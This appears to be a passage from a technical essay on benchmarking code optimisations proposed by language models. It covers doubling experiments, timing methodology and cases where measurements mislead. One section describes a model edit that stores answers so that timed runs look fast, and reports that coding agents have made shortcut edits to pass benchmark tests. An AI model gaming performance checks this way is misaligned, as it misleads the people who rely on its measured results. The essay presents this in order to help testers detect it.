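Yang and colleagues argue that models asked for slow inputs tend to produce merely long ones. They give the example of a program that looks for non-negative integers x and y such that ax + by = c. It tries pairs in two nested loops and stops when it finds a match. With a = b = 1 and c = 9,999, it finds one during the first pass of the outer loop. An equally long input, with a = b = 2 and the same c, makes the program search to the end, because 2x + 2y is always even and can't equal 9,999.

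Their tool, WEDGE, divides the work between a model and a fuzzer:

1. It runs the program on existing tests and picks two similar inputs with very different instruction counts.
2. The model compares how often each line ran and writes a condition that describes the slow case, such as "every item is larger than the next".
3. The tool inserts a check for that condition into the program.
4. A fuzzer that favours inputs reaching new code now has a reason to satisfy the condition. It makes its changes with a function that the model has also written, so that more of the altered inputs are valid.

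On 33,020 C++ competition programs, WEDGE's inputs made them execute about 85% more instructions on average than inputs from Yang and colleagues' adaptation of EvalPerf's method. Compared with the programs' default tests, WEDGE's inputs slowed them 363-fold on average, but the median slowdown was 1.65-fold, so a minority of programs with extreme slowdowns accounts for most of the average. The adapted EvalPerf inputs had median slowdowns of 1.54-fold and 1.63-fold, so the choice of method made little difference for a typical program in this collection.

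Yang and colleagues also re-measured the edits of three models from PIE, a project that trained language models to speed up C++ programs. The speedups are averages, and the last two columns give the share of programs that met PIE's criterion of executing at least 10% fewer instructions.

| Training data of the PIE model | Speedup in instructions, default tests | Speedup in instructions, WEDGE tests | Share improved, default tests | Share improved, WEDGE tests |
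|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected high-quality edits | 1.32 | 1.62 | 6.0% | 12.1% |
| Edits labelled with a target speed | 1.98 | 1.99 | 16.2% | 18.8% |
| The whole PIE dataset | 1.21 | 3.01 | 4.4% | 30.4% |

For the last model, the default tests hid most of the speedup measured in instructions. The speedup measured in seconds changed much less, from 1.32 to 1.38. One possible reason is that fixed overheads took up much of the running time of such short programs. The results show that better inputs can reveal improvements that ordinary tests miss, but not how many of these were asymptotic, because the tests don't measure each program across a range of input sizes.

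Inputs from a model or a fuzzer also need checking before timing. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of code translated between programming languages, has a model write increasingly demanding input generators, using the best from each round as examples for the next. It discards inputs on which the languages behave differently, for example because a number overflows in C++ but not in Python. The test-writing prompt in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (2026) forbids randomness inside loops and tells the model to work out the correct behaviour independently of the code. A test of an optimisation should at least check that the input is valid and that the original and optimised code give the same output on it. The measured time should exclude input generation.

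### Worst cases and production data

A worst-case input is the right test when strangers can choose what the program receives. Petsios and colleagues describe 2011 attacks on PHP, Python and Ruby web applications in which attackers sent keys that all landed in the same hash table bucket. In such programs, an edit that removes a quadratic worst case is valuable even if ordinary users never notice.

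An input of 10,000 a's in a row doesn't show how much time an edit will save on ordinary prose, which contains no such runs. A company that searches support tickets for short phrases would save little or no time with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt edit, despite its better complexity class.

Whether an input is unusual depends on the user. Lemieux and colleagues describe a word-counting program that stores its words in a hash table with a fixed 1,001 slots, each holding a list. A typical novel has fewer than 10,000 different words, so adding a new word means checking about five others on average. With a server log containing a million different e-mail addresses, that rises to about 500, and the total work grows quadratically with the number of addresses. A table that adds slots as it fills would be an asymptotic gain for the person with the server log, but a small constant-factor gain for the person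 counting words in novels.

Copying the production log ten times to make a larger input adds no new addresses, so the lists in the table stay the same length and the old program looks linear. Taking a random 1% of the lines to make a smaller input is also misleading, because it reduces the number of repeats per address. It's better to use real logs from periods of different lengths, such as a day, a week and three months, and to record the number of lines and distinct addresses in each.

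A report on an edit can then give the worst-case result and the result on real data separately. For the substring edit, it might say, "In the worst case, running time falls from Θ(nm) to Θ(n + m), where n is the text length and m is the pattern length, so the speedup doubles when both double. On 1 to 100 megabytes of support tickets, with patterns under 30 letters, there was no measurable speedup." The second result should include the largest size tested and the largest size the owner expects to need. If next year's data will be ten times as large as anything tested, the tester can generate data of that size with the same mix of words or addresses, and should label those measurements as synthetic.

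## Timing both versions as the input doubles

The tester can time both versions on a series of suitable inputs, each twice the size of the last. Many optimisations are proposed without any such timings. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation*, examined 2,260 performance changes proposed to open-source projects, half of them by AI coding agents. Of the changes that came with some evidence of validation, only about half included a performance measurement, and the share was much the same for agents and people.

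Most of the numbers in this section come from a constructed example. A company wants to find duplicates in a list of n customer records. Version A compares every pair of records in two nested loops and takes 40n² nanoseconds. A language model offers two replacements:

- Version B makes the same comparisons with tidier code inside the loops, and takes 16n² nanoseconds.
- Version C sorts the records first and then compares neighbours. It takes 2n log₂ n microseconds. Its steps are slow, as they might be if the sort calls an elaborate comparison function.

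### The procedure

At each size, the tester should:

1. Run both versions on the same input and check that their outputs match.
2. Give each version at least one untimed run to warm up.
3. Time both versions several times, mixing their runs together.
4. Reduce each version's timings to one figure that a single slow run can't distort.
5. Double n and start again.

If a run reaches the time limit T, the tester stops it, records "at least T" and leaves that version out at larger sizes. This Python function carries out the first four steps at one size, without the time limit:

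```python
import random, statistics, time

def measure(old, new, data, runs=15):
    # check the outputs; these runs also serve as the warm-up
    assert sorted(old(list(data))) == sorted(new(list(data)))
    times = {old: [], new: []}
    order = [old, new] * runs
    random.shuffle(order)
    for version in order:
        copy = list(data)
        start = time.perf_counter()
        version(copy)
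        times[version].append(time.perf_counter() - start)
    return statistics.median(times[old]), statistics.median(times[new])
```

The function sorts the outputs before comparing them because A may list the duplicates in their original order and C in sorted order. Without this comparison, an incorrect program could get the better time. Qiu and colleagues give the example of the Fermat test for prime numbers, which is fast but accepts some numbers that aren't prime.

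Each run gets a fresh copy of the data because C might sort the list in place. Every later run would then receive a sorted list, which Python's sort handles in linear time.

Chen and Revels (2016) warn in *Robust benchmarking in noisy environments* that a compiler may remove key parts of a benchmark as dead code, so in compiled languages the timed runs should also do something with their results.

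Warm-up runs keep one-off work, such as loading libraries or, in Java, compiling the code, out of the timings. Chen and Revels point out that many benchmarks have no distinct warm-up phase and that timings may keep drifting after warm-up, so it's worth plotting them in the order they were taken. People who don't want to write their own script can use ExpOse, a tool Kapfhammer describes for running doubling experiments.

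### The order of the runs

Timing all the old version's runs before the new version's is risky, because the machine's speed may change in between. If a laptop heats up and slows its processor by 10%, the new version looks about 10% slower than it is. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (Melis, 2026) argues that testers can't reliably compare absolute times from separate experiments, and should measure the difference between programs within one experiment.

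Strict alternation deals with slow drift, but each version then always runs right after the other. If A's long runs heat the processor, C always starts on a hot processor, while A starts after a short run of C. A's runs also get longer as n grows, so the bias may grow with n and look like a trend in the speedup.

Randomising the order within each pair of runs doesn't fully solve this. Each version still follows the other about three-quarters of the time, and Melis shows that the resulting bias can persist however many pairs the tester runs. Shuffling all the runs at one size together, as the function above does, brings that proportion close to half. Melis proves that the bias then shrinks towards zero as the number of runs increases.

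The proof assumes that disturbances affect both programs alike. That is plausible for A and B, which do nearly the same work, but less so for A and C if C uses more memory, since another program competing for memory could slow C more than A. Melis notes that even unlimited data couldn't separate such an effect from a real difference in speed. Repeating the experiment on another day or machine gives some protection.

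Cloud machines are harder to control because other customers' programs may share the hardware. *The Early Microbenchmark Catches the Bug* (2023) uses duet benchmarking, which runs both versions at the same time on one virtual machine, with half the resources each, so that a disturbance affects both. *Duet Benchmarking* (2020) attributes the improvement in accuracy to this shared interference. The technique suits versions of similar speed. At n = 100,000, C would finish within seconds and A would then run alone for minutes, unless the tester kept restarting C.

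### Choosing an average

Suppose five runs take 20.1, 20.3, 20.2, 27.9 and 20.4 milliseconds, and the fourth is slow because another program interrupted it. The mean is 21.8, but the median is 20.3 and the minimum is 20.1.

Other averages also resist outliers. *COFFE* (Peng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) measures each test 12 times and drops the highest and lowest results before taking the mean. Qiu and colleagues use the Hodges–Lehmann estimator, the median of the averages of all pairs of timings. Both methods give 20.3 here.

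Chen and Revels prefer the minimum. They reason that interruptions only add time, so the fastest run is closest to the program's true running time. In repeated trials of one benchmark, the mean, the median and a trimmed mean all moved between two levels, while the minimum clustered around a single value. On some of their benchmarks, even averages of 10,000 timings drifted or split into two clusters.

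The minimum can mislead if the variation comes from the program itself. For a quicksort that picks its pivots at random, the minimum is the time of the run with the luckiest pivots. If a version creates so much temporary data that the language has to clean up memory in most runs but not all, the minimum leaves out the time spent on cleanup. The median is safer in both cases. The tester should use the same statistic for both versions at every size. If that is the minimum, both versions should also get the same number of runs at every size, because the fastest of 50 runs is usually faster than the fastest of five.

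Chen and Revels put the accuracy of system timers at around a microsecond, so a single timing of a very short run, such as a three-microsecond call, is unreliable. Timing a thousand calls together and dividing the total by a thousand gives a reliable time per call.

A handful of runs at each input size is usually enough to see that a speedup has doubled. Small differences take far more runs. In Melis's worst-case analysis, detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many.

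### Runs that reach the time limit

With a 60-second limit, A finishes at n = 20,000, which takes 16 seconds, but not at n = 40,000, which would take 64. Statisticians call the time of a stopped run right-censored, because the tester knows only that it is at least 60 seconds. Qiu and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for treating the limit as the running time, which makes slow programs look faster than they are.

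The same mistake can hide an asymptotic gain. C takes 0.57 seconds at n = 20,000, 1.22 at 40,000 and 2.61 at 80,000. Someone who entered 60 seconds for A at the last two sizes would calculate speedups of 28, 49 and 23, and might conclude that the speedup had peaked. The correct entries are "28", "at least 49" and "at least 23". The true speedups are 28, 52 and 98.

If the new version reaches the time limit and the old one finishes, the speedup is at most the old time divided by the limit. If both reach the limit, that input size gives no information about the speedup.

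The tester can often predict when a run will reach the limit. A's time quadruples with each doubling, so the run after a 16-second run should take about 64 seconds. The tester can use this estimate for planning but should label it as an extrapolation in the results. For a quadratic program, running every smaller size once adds only about a third to the time of one run at the largest size.

### Seconds, instructions and operations

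Users notice wall time, the time that passes on a clock, but it is noisy, so some researchers count the instructions the processor executes instead. For COFFE, Peng and colleagues repeatedly ran the reference solutions of four programming benchmarks. Times varied by 2.4% to 5.7% on average and instruction counts by no more than 0.005%. Yang and colleagues found average variations of 12% in time and 0.03% in instruction count. They took both measurements with `perf`, a standard Linux tool that adds little overhead.

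Instruction counts are also attractive for training because they are stable. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation* (2025) takes logarithms of the counts, because the raw values vary widely, and uses the results to compare a model's programs with one another.

An instruction count leaves out how long the instructions take. The COFFE paper uses a textbook formula:

CPU time = instructions × clock cycles per instruction × time per cycle.

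The number of cycles per instruction depends on the program as well as the machine, so a lower instruction count doesn't always mean a shorter running time. Suppose an edit cuts the instructions by 20%, from 10 billion to 8 billion, but the new code waits for memory more often and averages 1.5 cycles per instruction instead of 1. On a processor that runs 4 billion cycles per second, the time rises by 20%, from 2.5 seconds to 3.

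In the COFFE experiments, the correlation between instruction count and running time was 0.96 to 1.00. Those runs used the benchmarks' original correctness tests, which mostly have small inputs, so the result is weaker evidence about large ones. Some edits also reduce running time without reducing the instruction count. Tiling a loop leaves the arithmetic unchanged, and splitting work among threads shortens the wait without reducing the total work. A program executes few instructions while it waits for a database, so an edit that removes most of the waiting may barely change the count.

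A third option is to count a chosen operation, such as comparisons. Emory University's *Doubling Time and Other Useful Approximations* does this with a counter that goes up by one each time the operation runs. For a program with no random choices, the count is exact and the same on every machine, but it doesn't include how long each operation takes. A and B both make n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, even though B is 2.5 times as fast. At n = 1,000, A makes 499,500 comparisons and C makes about 11,000, a ratio of about 45, but C is only twice as fast. The count also leaves out any work the tester didn't think to count, such as the moves inside `pop(0)`.

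Instruction and operation counts are most useful for finding the growth rate, and wall time is most useful for deciding whether to adopt the edit. If wall time grows faster than the instruction count, each instruction is taking longer on average, often because the data no longer fits in the processor's caches.

### The doubling ratio

Suppose a program's running time is T(n) = a·nᵏ. Doubling the input multiplies the time by

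T(2n)/T(n) = a·(2n)ᵏ / (a·nᵏ) = 2ᵏ.

If a program's running time is a·n^k for input size n, doubling n multiplies the time by 2^k. The constant factor a cancels in this ratio, so a faster processor or a tidier loop doesn't change it. The exponent k is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of 2 means linear growth, 4 means quadratic and 8 means cubic.

Sedgewick and Wayne, in *Analysis of Algorithms*, time a program with three nested loops that counts the triples in a list that add up to zero. It takes 0.21 seconds for 1,000 numbers, 1.63 for 2,000 and 12.8 for 4,000. The two doublings multiply the time by 7.8 and 7.9, close to the factor of 8 expected for a cubic program. Once the exponent k is known, one timing at a large size gives the constant a in a·nᵏ, according to Princeton University's slides. For example, version A has k = 2 and takes 4 seconds at n = 10,000, so a is 4 seconds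 divided by 10,000², or 40 nanoseconds.

If T(n) = a·nᵏ·log n, the ratio has an extra factor of log(2n)/log n, so

T(2n)/T(n) = 2ᵏ × (1 + 1/log₂ n).

The excess over 2ᵏ shrinks very slowly:

| Growth | Ratio at n = 1,000 | Ratio at n = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| log n | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1 |
| n | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| n log n | 2.20 | 2.10 | 2 |
| n² | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| n² log n | 4.40 | 4.20 | 4 |
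| n³ | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The doubling test can't identify logarithmic factors, according to Princeton's slides and Taylor University's course notes. For example, a measured ratio of 2.2 fits n log n, n to the power 1.14, or a linear program with a 10% timing error. Fitting a curve to the times at all the sizes together uses more of the data.

Early ratios can be far from the limit. Sedgewick and Wayne's doubling test on the triples problem gives ratios of 2.7, 4.8, 6.9, 7.7, 8.0 and 8.0 for sizes from 250 to 8,000. Fixed overheads take up much of the time at first and pull the ratio down. Lower-order terms can also push it up. In Emory University's example, the number of operations grows like n⁴, so the ratio should approach 16, but it starts at 29.3 for n = 4, which would suggest almost n⁵, and reaches 16.2 only at n = 128. The tester should keep doubling until successive ratios agree, and estimate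 k from the last few.

Sedgewick and Wayne's program times each size only once. Its sample output includes two timings at n = 4,000, one of 4.5 seconds with a ratio of 8.0 and one of 3.9 seconds with a ratio of 6.6. Several runs per size would make the ratios less erratic.

### Doubling ratio of the speedup

The same test works on the speedup, S(n):

S(2n)/S(n) = (old version's doubling ratio) / (new version's doubling ratio).

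If the old version's running time grows like n to the power k_old and the new version's like n to the power k_new, doubling the input multiplies the speedup (old time divided by new time) by 2 to the power (k_old − k_new). The result is 1 when both versions grow at the same rate, which means the gain is a constant factor. It is 2 when the optimisation reduces the growth from n² to n.

Dividing one version's doubling ratio by the other's is often more reliable than using either ratio alone. If the machine slows down by 10% between the runs at n and the runs at 2n, the original version's ratio rises from 4 to 4.4. The new version's ratio also rises by 10%, so the slowdown cancels in the division.

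The duplicate-records example gives these times and speedups:

| n | A: nested loops | B: tidied loops | C: sort first | Speedup of B over A | Speedup of C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 0.16 ms | 1.3 ms | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 40 ms | 16 ms | 20 ms | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 4 s | 1.6 s | 0.27 s | 2.5 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 400 s | 160 s | 3.3 s | 2.5 | 120 |

A benchmark that used only n = 1,000 would rank B above C. Measuring again at n = 2,000 would show that B's speedup is still 2.5, while C's has risen from 2.0 to 3.6. The ratio S(2n)/S(n) is exactly 1 for B and 1.82 for C, and C's ratio rises slowly towards 2 at larger sizes.

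Real measurements of a constant-factor gain approach 1 gradually. Suppose A and B each also take 20 milliseconds to start. Doubling n repeatedly from 500 to 16,000 then gives values of 1.33, 1.29, 1.12, 1.03 and 1.01 for B. Someone who stopped after two doublings might think B had a better growth rate.

An edit that takes a program from n log n to n also gives values just above 1, but they fall much more slowly. Doubling from n = 1,000 multiplies the speedup by 1.10, and doubling from n = 16,000 still multiplies it by 1.07. If each timing has an error of about 2%, a ratio made from four timings has an error of about 4%, so a single doubling is weak evidence. Comparing the first size with the last works better, because the speedup rises by 70% between n = 1,000 and n = 128,000 while the error stays at about 4%.

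### The crossover size

The running times of A and C, in nanoseconds, are equal when

40n² = 2,000·n·log₂ n, so n = 50·log₂ n.

This equation has no simple exact solution, but repeated substitution solves it quickly. Putting n = 1,000 into the right-hand side gives 498. Substituting each result back in gives 448, then 440, then 439, so the crossover size is about 440 records.

For B and C, the equation is 16n² = 2,000·n·log₂ n, or n = 125·log₂ n. Iterating from 1,000 again gives 1,246, 1,285, 1,291 and 1,292, so the crossover is at about 1,290 records. Tidying the loops almost tripled the size at which sorting becomes worthwhile. A fair comparison would tidy C as well. If that also made C 2.5 times as fast, its crossover with B would fall back to 440.

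With real programs, the tester can find the crossover without a formula. In the doubling series, C's speedup over A is 0.63 at n = 250 and 1.1 at n = 500, so the crossover is between those sizes. Timing both programs at a few more sizes in that range will locate it.

The result applies to the machine it was measured on. Sedgewick and Wayne hypothesise that changing computers multiplies an algorithm's running time by a constant, which may be very large. They put the difference between a 1970s VAX and a recent MacBook at a factor of 10,000. The crossover doesn't move if the constant is the same for both versions, but it rises if a new machine speeds up the loops more than the sort, even though the complexity classes stay the same.

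The choice between B and C depends on the input sizes in actual use. Below the crossover at 1,290 records, B is faster, even though its gain is only a constant factor. A clinic that checks 300 records at a time waits 1.4 milliseconds with B and 4.9 with C. For an insurer with 50,000 records, B takes 40 seconds and C takes 1.6.

Some programs handle both short and long lists. Suppose a service processes 10,000 lists of 300 records and one list of 50,000 records every day. B needs about 54 seconds of computing time and C about 51. A program that checks each list's length and uses B below 1,290 records and C above needs 16 seconds, but it adds a second method to test and maintain.

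If nobody knows how large the lists will get, C is the safer choice. It takes 3.5 milliseconds longer than B on a list of 300 records, but 38 seconds less on a list of 50,000.

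## Cases in which the measurements mislead

A speedup that keeps rising as the input grows usually indicates an asymptotic gain, and one that levels off usually indicates a constant-factor gain, but both patterns can have other causes. Several examples below reuse version A, which finds duplicates among n customer records in 40n² nanoseconds, and version C, which sorts the records first and takes 2n log₂ n microseconds.

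### Stored results that survive between runs

Suppose a language model leaves A's nested loops alone but makes the program store each answer and return it when the same list comes in again. The loops run only during the warm-up. In every timed run, the program just reads through the list to look up the stored answer, which might take 10 nanoseconds per record. The measured speedup is 4,000 at n = 1,000 and 8,000 at n = 2,000, as it would be after a change from n² to n.

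Copying the list before each run doesn't help, because the copy has the same contents. The tester should give every run a list of the same size with different records, or start a new process each time, which brings the new version's time back to about 40n². *SWE-Opt* rebuilds the input and resets any changed data before each call, but this works only if the reset also empties the store that the edit added. This check is worthwhile because coding agents have made shortcut edits in benchmark tests.

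Storing results saves time if real inputs repeat. If a share h of the calls are repeats and looking up an answer takes almost no time, the average time per call falls to 1 − h times its original value, and the speedup levels off at 1/(1 − h). If nine in ten calls are repeats, the speedup is a constant factor of 10.

### Early exits and fast paths

A different edit to A might first check, in linear time, whether all the records are different. If they are, the program returns an empty list; otherwise it runs the old loops. If the check takes 100 nanoseconds per record, the speedup on lists without duplicates is 4,000 at n = 10,000 and doubles each time n doubles. On a list with even one duplicate, the speedup is 1.

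To catch this, the tester can slightly change each test input, here by copying one record over another. A tool that counts how often each line runs would also show that the loops never ran. If one real list in a hundred contains a duplicate, and those lists are no shorter than the others, the exit cuts the total running time by a factor of at most 100.

Measurements can also mislead when an edit adds a fast path for only one data type. An edit may handle whole numbers with a hash set and send everything else to the old loops. A test with customer numbers such as 10482 then shows an asymptotic gain, while real data with codes such as "C-10482" shows none. A single text entry in a column of numbers can force a program off its fast path.

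The remedy is to repeat the doubling test with every data type that occurs in real use, including mixtures and missing values. Data type is one of the settings *SWE-Opt* can vary, but its median task has only six combinations of settings, so it can't cover every type a user might have.

### Start-up time in the new version

When both versions have the same start-up time, a constant-factor gain looks smaller than it is on small inputs and approaches its true value as the input grows. The effect is stronger if only the new version has a long start-up. For example, suppose the old version of a program needs 10 microseconds per item. The new version divides the work among eight processes, which take half a second to start, and then needs 1.25 microseconds per item.

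| n | Old version | New version | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 s | 0.51 s | 0.20 |
| 20,000 | 0.2 s | 0.53 s | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 1 s | 0.63 s | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 s | 1.75 s | 5.7 |
| 10,000,000 | 100 s | 13 s | 7.7 |

The first doubling of n multiplies the speedup by 1.95, close to the factor of 2 expected when running time changes from n² to n. But the speedup can never exceed 8, so the optimisation improves only the constant factor.

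Timing each version on an almost empty input and subtracting that time from its other timings gives a speedup of 8 at every size. The subtraction is reliable only at the larger sizes, because at n = 10,000 the new version's real work takes 12.5 milliseconds and a 2% error in its total time would be 10 milliseconds.

### Outgrowing the processor's cache

A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If the old version uses more memory per item than the new one, it outgrows the cache sooner, and its time per item rises while the new version's stays the same.

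For example, two versions of a program might each look up n records in random order. A lookup takes 10 nanoseconds if the record is in the cache and 80 if it isn't. The old version uses 200 bytes per record, so it fills the 32-megabyte cache at 160,000 records. The new version uses 20 bytes per record and fills it at 1.6 million.

| n | Old version, per lookup | New version, per lookup | Speedup |
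|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 | 10 ns | 10 ns | 1.0 |
| 320,000 | 45 ns | 10 ns | 4.5 |
| 640,000 | 63 ns | 10 ns | 6.3 |
| 1,280,000 | 71 ns | 10 ns | 7.1 |
| 2,560,000 | 76 ns | 36 ns | 2.1 |
| 5,120,000 | 78 ns | 58 ns | 1.3 |

A tester who stopped at 1,280,000 records would see a rising speedup, but both versions do n lookups. Counting instructions shows that only the constant factor differs, because the ratio between the two counts stays the same at every size. The tester can also use a machine with a different cache size, where the rise should start at a different n. Running out of main memory has a similar but much larger effect, because the computer starts moving data to and from disk.

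### Constant-factor gains in the thousands

Moving a Python loop into compiled code can make it dozens of times as fast. Vector instructions, which apply one operation to several values at once, and extra processor cores can each multiply that gain. The table shows version A with all three changes, using assumed gains of 50, 8 and 16 times, and excludes the time needed to start the threads.

| Version | n = 10,000 | n = 20,000 | Doubling ratio | Speedup over A |
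|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nested loops in Python | 4 s | 16 s | 4 | 1 |
| Same loops, compiled | 80 ms | 320 ms | 4 | 50 |
| Compiled, with vector instructions | 10 ms | 40 ms | 4 | 400 |
| Compiled, with vector instructions, on 16 cores | 0.6 ms | 2.5 ms | 4 | 6,400 |
| C: sort first, in Python | 0.27 s | 0.57 s | 2.15 | 15, then 28 |

The new version still compares every pair of records, although a speedup of 6,400 may suggest a new algorithm. Its doubling ratio, which is still 4, shows this. It may still be the best choice in practice, because it is over 400 times as fast as C at n = 10,000. C becomes faster only above about 7.3 million records, where both take five and a half minutes.

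Parallel hardware can also make a constant-factor gain look asymptotic. On a graphics processor with 10,000 arithmetic units, a loop over independent items may take about as long for 10,000 items as for 100, so it seems to run in constant time over that range. Once every unit is busy, the running time grows with the number of items, and the speedup over a linear-time loop levels off.

The tester should therefore include input sizes far above the number of processing units or, on an ordinary processor, restrict both versions to one thread. *SWE-Opt* runs each program on one core and limits the numerical libraries to a single thread. This removes the ambiguity but also hides the time a parallel version would save its users.

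### A cost that both versions share

An asymptotic gain in one part of a program may hardly affect the total running time. Suppose a program reads n customer records from a file, at 8 microseconds per record, and then scans them for one customer, at 2 microseconds per record. The file is sorted by customer number, so a language model replaces the scan with a binary search. With a million records, the search time falls from 2 seconds to well under a millisecond, but the total falls only from 10 seconds to 8 because the program still reads every record.

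Amdahl's law gives the ceiling on such a speedup. Let p be the share of the old running time that the program spends in the edited part, and suppose the edit makes that part s times as fast. If the old running time is 1, the new one is (1 − p) + p/s, so

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

However large s becomes, S stays below 1/(1 − p). Here p is 0.2, so the ceiling is 1/0.8 = 1.25 at every size.

Timing the two stages separately shows that the search went from Θ(n) to Θ(log n), but the whole program is still Θ(n). For someone who runs one search per file, this is a constant-factor gain. A server that reads the file once and then answers k searches can become at most 1 + k/4 times faster, which is 251 times for a thousand searches.

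The ceiling also rises with n if the edited part grows faster than the shared cost. Suppose reading takes 50 microseconds per record and the program then runs version A. The ceiling is

(50,000n + 40n²) / 50,000n = 1 + n/1,250.

Replacing A with C gives a speedup of 1.3 at 1,000 records, where the ceiling is 1.8, and a speedup of 49 at 100,000 records, where the ceiling is 81. A tester who had only small files might conclude that sorting made little difference.

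*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why a better growth rate in one part of a program needs closer examination. Its system, ACCLAIM, combines language models with a conventional compiler. ACCLAIM optimised a path-finding program that requested memory separately for each row of a grid, and the new version makes only two requests. Mikek and colleagues correctly describe this as reducing the number of requests from linear in the number of rows to constant.

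But the program also has to read every cell. If one memory request took as long as processing 100 cells, removing the requests would save about 9% of the time on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, and a smaller share on a larger one. ACCLAIM's version was 1,384 times as fast on average over ten grids from 5 × 5 to 1,000 × 1,000, so most of that speedup probably came from other changes, such as a simpler search. The average doesn't show whether the speedup grew with the size of the grid.

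### Growth that starts beyond the tested range

An edit sometimes removes a term that is too small to notice at the sizes tested. For example, a program might take n items from the front of a Python list with `pop(0)` and spend 10 microseconds processing each. Moving the remaining items forward might take 0.1n² nanoseconds in total. If a double-ended queue makes that time negligible, the program speeds up by a factor of 1 + n/100,000.

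The speedup is 1.001 at n = 100 and 1.1 at n = 10,000, so a tester could increase n a hundredfold and see almost no improvement. At n = 1,000,000 the speedup is 11. Timing the queue operations without the work on each item would reveal the quadratic term at much smaller n. The tester should also run both versions at the largest size the owner expects, if the old version can finish.

Mikek and colleagues designed ACCLAIM's tests with this problem in mind. A language model writes a script that generates inputs of any requested size, and the system times each program on five inputs whose sizes span several orders of magnitude.

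### Fast matrix multiplication

Some algorithms have a better complexity class but a constant factor so large that no real input reaches the crossover size. Matrix multiplication is the best-known example. Multiplying two n × n matrices directly from the definition takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method recursively to blocks of larger matrices takes about n^2.81 operations.

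Each doubling of n should multiply the speedup by 8/7, or about 1.14. The speedup rises by only about 70% from n = 1,000 to n = 16,000, so it looks constant over a short range.

Strassen's method needs more additions and more data movement. *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) calculates that Strassen's method takes fewer arithmetic operations than the ordinary method for n × n matrices from n = 16, but the earlier CPU and GPU implementations it lists became faster only at sizes between 896 and 20,000. *Part of the Strassen algorithm can speed up matrix multiplication* (2026) reports lower crossovers for a partial version of the method against the standard library BLAS, at sizes of about 500, 750 and 2,500 for one, two and three levels of blocks.

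Strassen's full method improves the complexity class only if the number of levels grows with n. Any fixed number of levels gives a constant-factor gain. With ordinary multiplication inside the blocks, one level reduces the number of multiplications to 87.5% of n³, and three levels reduce it to 67%.

Theorists have pushed the exponent much lower. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) gives 2.371177 as the best published bound before OpenAI's recent work, barely below the 2.3755 that Coppersmith and Winograd reached in 1990. OpenAI then released a proof that the exponent is at most 2.25 for matrices of complex numbers. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended this bound to every field, including the finite number systems used in cryptography.

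A better exponent doesn't always come with a usable program. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) says that OpenAI's argument is non-constructive and that there is no matrix size at which it would be competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) constructs an explicit algorithm. Its basic step recovers c + 2 results from c polynomial multiplications, and repeating the step often enough gives any exponent above a limit that depends on c. The limit is about 2.37 for c = 10 and 2.26 for c = 100. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constant factors are enormous.

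A large constant can make an algorithm with a better complexity class slower at every practical input size. If one method for n × n matrices takes n³ steps and another takes a million times n^2.25, they break even at n = 100 million. Each matrix would then have 10¹⁶ entries and fill 80 petabytes at eight bytes per entry. Before accepting an edit for its complexity class, a reviewer should estimate the break-even size and compare it with the largest input the program will get.

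### Counting bits with one instruction

In some borderline cases, people can disagree about the kind of gain even when they agree on the measurements. Another program in Mikek and colleagues' paper counts the 1s in the binary forms of the whole numbers from 1 to k. Its inner loop checks each number one binary digit at a time, so the program takes O(k log k) steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, replaced the inner loop with a single bit-counting operation. Mikek and colleagues give the new running time as O(k), with a footnote that this requires hardware that counts bits in constant time. Processors with the common x86-64 design have an instruction that does this for numbers of up to 64 bits.

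The program stores each number in 32 bits, including a sign bit, so the inner loop never makes more than 31 passes. The loop averages about 9 passes per number for k = 1,000, 19 for k = 1,000,000 and 30 for the largest possible k, about 2.1 billion. The speedup can therefore rise with k, as it does after an asymptotic gain, but only up to a fixed limit.

The claim still fails if the width is allowed to grow. A number with b bits would need about b/64 of these instructions, compared with b steps for a loop that reads one bit at a time, so the gain would level off at a factor of 64. But treating everything as constant because the width is fixed would go too far, since a fixed width also fixes the largest k, and every version of the program would then count as constant-time.

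The clearest description includes the limit, as in "replaces an inner loop of up to 31 passes with one instruction". The compiler then used vector instructions to count the bits of several numbers at once. This is more clearly a constant-factor gain, and Mikek and colleagues say it can make the program another four times as fast.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced a different edit, which calculates how often each binary digit is 1 across the whole range in O(log k) steps. For k = 1,000,000, it makes 20 passes instead of about 19 million, and the improvement doesn't depend on a special instruction.

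Fixed limits can also allow an asymptotic gain. A program that sorts n people by age can count how many have each age, which takes about n + 120 steps instead of n log n. With ten-digit customer numbers instead of ages, the same method would need ten billion counters.

### A second quantity that stays fixed in the test

A speedup can seem to stay constant as the input grows because the test holds the wrong quantity fixed, such as the block list in the shop example. One *SWE-Opt* task concerns a function in pandas, a data analysis library, that replaces values in a column by looking them up in a dictionary. The benchmark varies both the length of the column and the number of values to replace. If a company's dictionary grows as the company adds products, a test that lengthens only the column could miss an asymptotic gain.

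*SWE-Opt* also has a task on sorting examples into classes, where the expert patch helps more as the number of classes grows. Its tests use 5, 10 and 20 classes. A tester who added more examples but kept five classes would underestimate the patch. To choose which quantities to vary, a tester can start with the list made from reading the code and ask the program's owner which ones have grown over the past year.

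### Time saved by using more memory

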